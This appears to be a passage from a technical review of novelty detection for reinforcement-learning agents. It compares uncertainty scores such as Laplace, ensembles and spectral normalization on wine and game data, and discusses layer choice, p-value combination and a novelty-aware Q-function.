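The team also trained networks on 11 chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether the uncertainty scores could distinguish red wines from white ones. In a harder version of the test, they kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance. The Laplace method in the table estimates uncertainty from a single trained network.

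| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, distance-matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, ordinary network | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Laplace, spectral normalization | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance to 10 nearest raw inputs | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained on labelled red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Spectral normalization improved novelty detection from the features, but only to about the level achieved with distances between raw inputs. The classifier trained with labels shows how much evidence of novelty remained in the matched wines.

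This is a bigger drawback for images, where the raw distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how much their difference matters. Suppose a displaced coin changes 75 of the 12,288 pixel values by 0.5 each, and dimmer light changes all of them by 0.1. The Euclidean distance from the original image is 4.3 for the displaced coin and 11.1 for the dimmer light. A network that preserved those distances would make the dimmer light, which is harmless, look more than twice as novel as the displaced coin.

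*Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) and *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) apply spectral normalization to agents, but as an aid to training. Charpentier and colleagues came closer to testing both goals, using deep kernel learning agents and posterior network agents. These agents detected noise much better than the dropout and ensemble agents, and they consistently became more uncertain when the researchers perturbed the observations. Perturbed actions were the hardest case for every method. The deep kernel learning and posterior network agents also learned their tasks about as quickly as the others, so better detection did not obviously reduce reward, at least on tasks where the observation is a list of four to eight numbers.

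### Leaving the policy as it is

An engineer who can't retrain the agent can still choose which layer the detector reads. Earlier layers may retain information that later layers discard. The coin feature in Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent and the best failure scores in O'Mahoney and Havoutis's robot tests both came from earlier layers. However, an earlier layer will probably also react to more changes in wallpaper and lighting.

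Scoring several layers avoids having to pick one, but more scores mean more chances of a false alarm. If the detector reads five layers and raises an alarm when any of them looks unusual, each layer needs a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.2% to guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%.

Another approach is to turn each score into a p-value and combine the p-values. Fisher's method adds up $-2\ln p$ over the scores and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. This assumes that the scores are independent, but scores from successive layers of one network are not. In the extreme case of two identical scores, the total exceeds the 5% threshold of 9.49 whenever $p$ is below 0.093, so the real false-alarm rate is 9.3%. Recalibrating the combined score on familiar episodes fixes this. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) tests combined p-values on image classifiers, but it uses windows of independent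 images, and successive frames of a game are not independent.

Adding a poor score can also make a good one much worse. In the wine test, Wizgall and colleagues added each network's estimate of data noise to its uncertainty score, which lowered the AUROC of the spectrally normalized Laplace method from 0.982 to 0.735. Li and colleagues argue that, in image classifiers, combining features with class scores doesn't solve the basic problem either, because both come from the same network.

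If the actor and critic are separate networks, the engineer can keep a separate novelty score for each. The PPO critic kept much more level information than the actor, so an alarm from the critic alone might mean that the level looks new but the features behind the agent's actions do not. An alarm from the actor would be more worrying. Both interpretations are guesses based on the information measures. Running the critic at deployment requires one more forward pass per step. Separate networks needn't be larger overall, because in the Procgen experiments they outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

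Scoring the raw observation as well as the embedding can also separate some of the cases. If only the embedding looks new, the network has amplified a small change, as it did with the adversarial frames on Atari. If the image looks new but its embedding looks ordinary, the network has filtered out the change. This happens with new wallpaper, but also with a large obstacle that the agent never learned to represent, and the two scores don't distinguish these cases. Both scores may miss a displaced coin. For a nearest-neighbor detector, the raw images also take up about 12 gigabytes per million frames, six times as much as the embeddings.

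Some work on images tries to separate harmless changes from important ones within the features. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) derives separate scores for changes in style and in meaning, for use with classifiers. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (2023) ranks features by how stable they are across training environments, to detect new content while ignoring style. Applying this ranking to a game-playing agent would mean recording levels with several backgrounds and dropping the activations that vary most between them. The engineer has to know in advance which variations are harmless, and the detector misses any novelty that affects only the dropped activations.

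*GUARD* (2026) trains a separate Q-function for a robot policy, using anomaly scores of the policy's inputs as part of the reward. The Q-function then steers the robot's actions toward success and away from unfamiliar inputs. If an action leads, ten steps later, to an input with an anomaly score of 5, and the reward is the negative of that score, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the action's value drops by $0.9^{10} \times 5$, or about 1.7, while the current input still looks normal. The Q-function learns about control and novelty together, and can predict trouble that the current input's anomaly score doesn't show. But it learns about novelty only from the anomaly score, so a change that leaves the score low at every step has no effect on the values.
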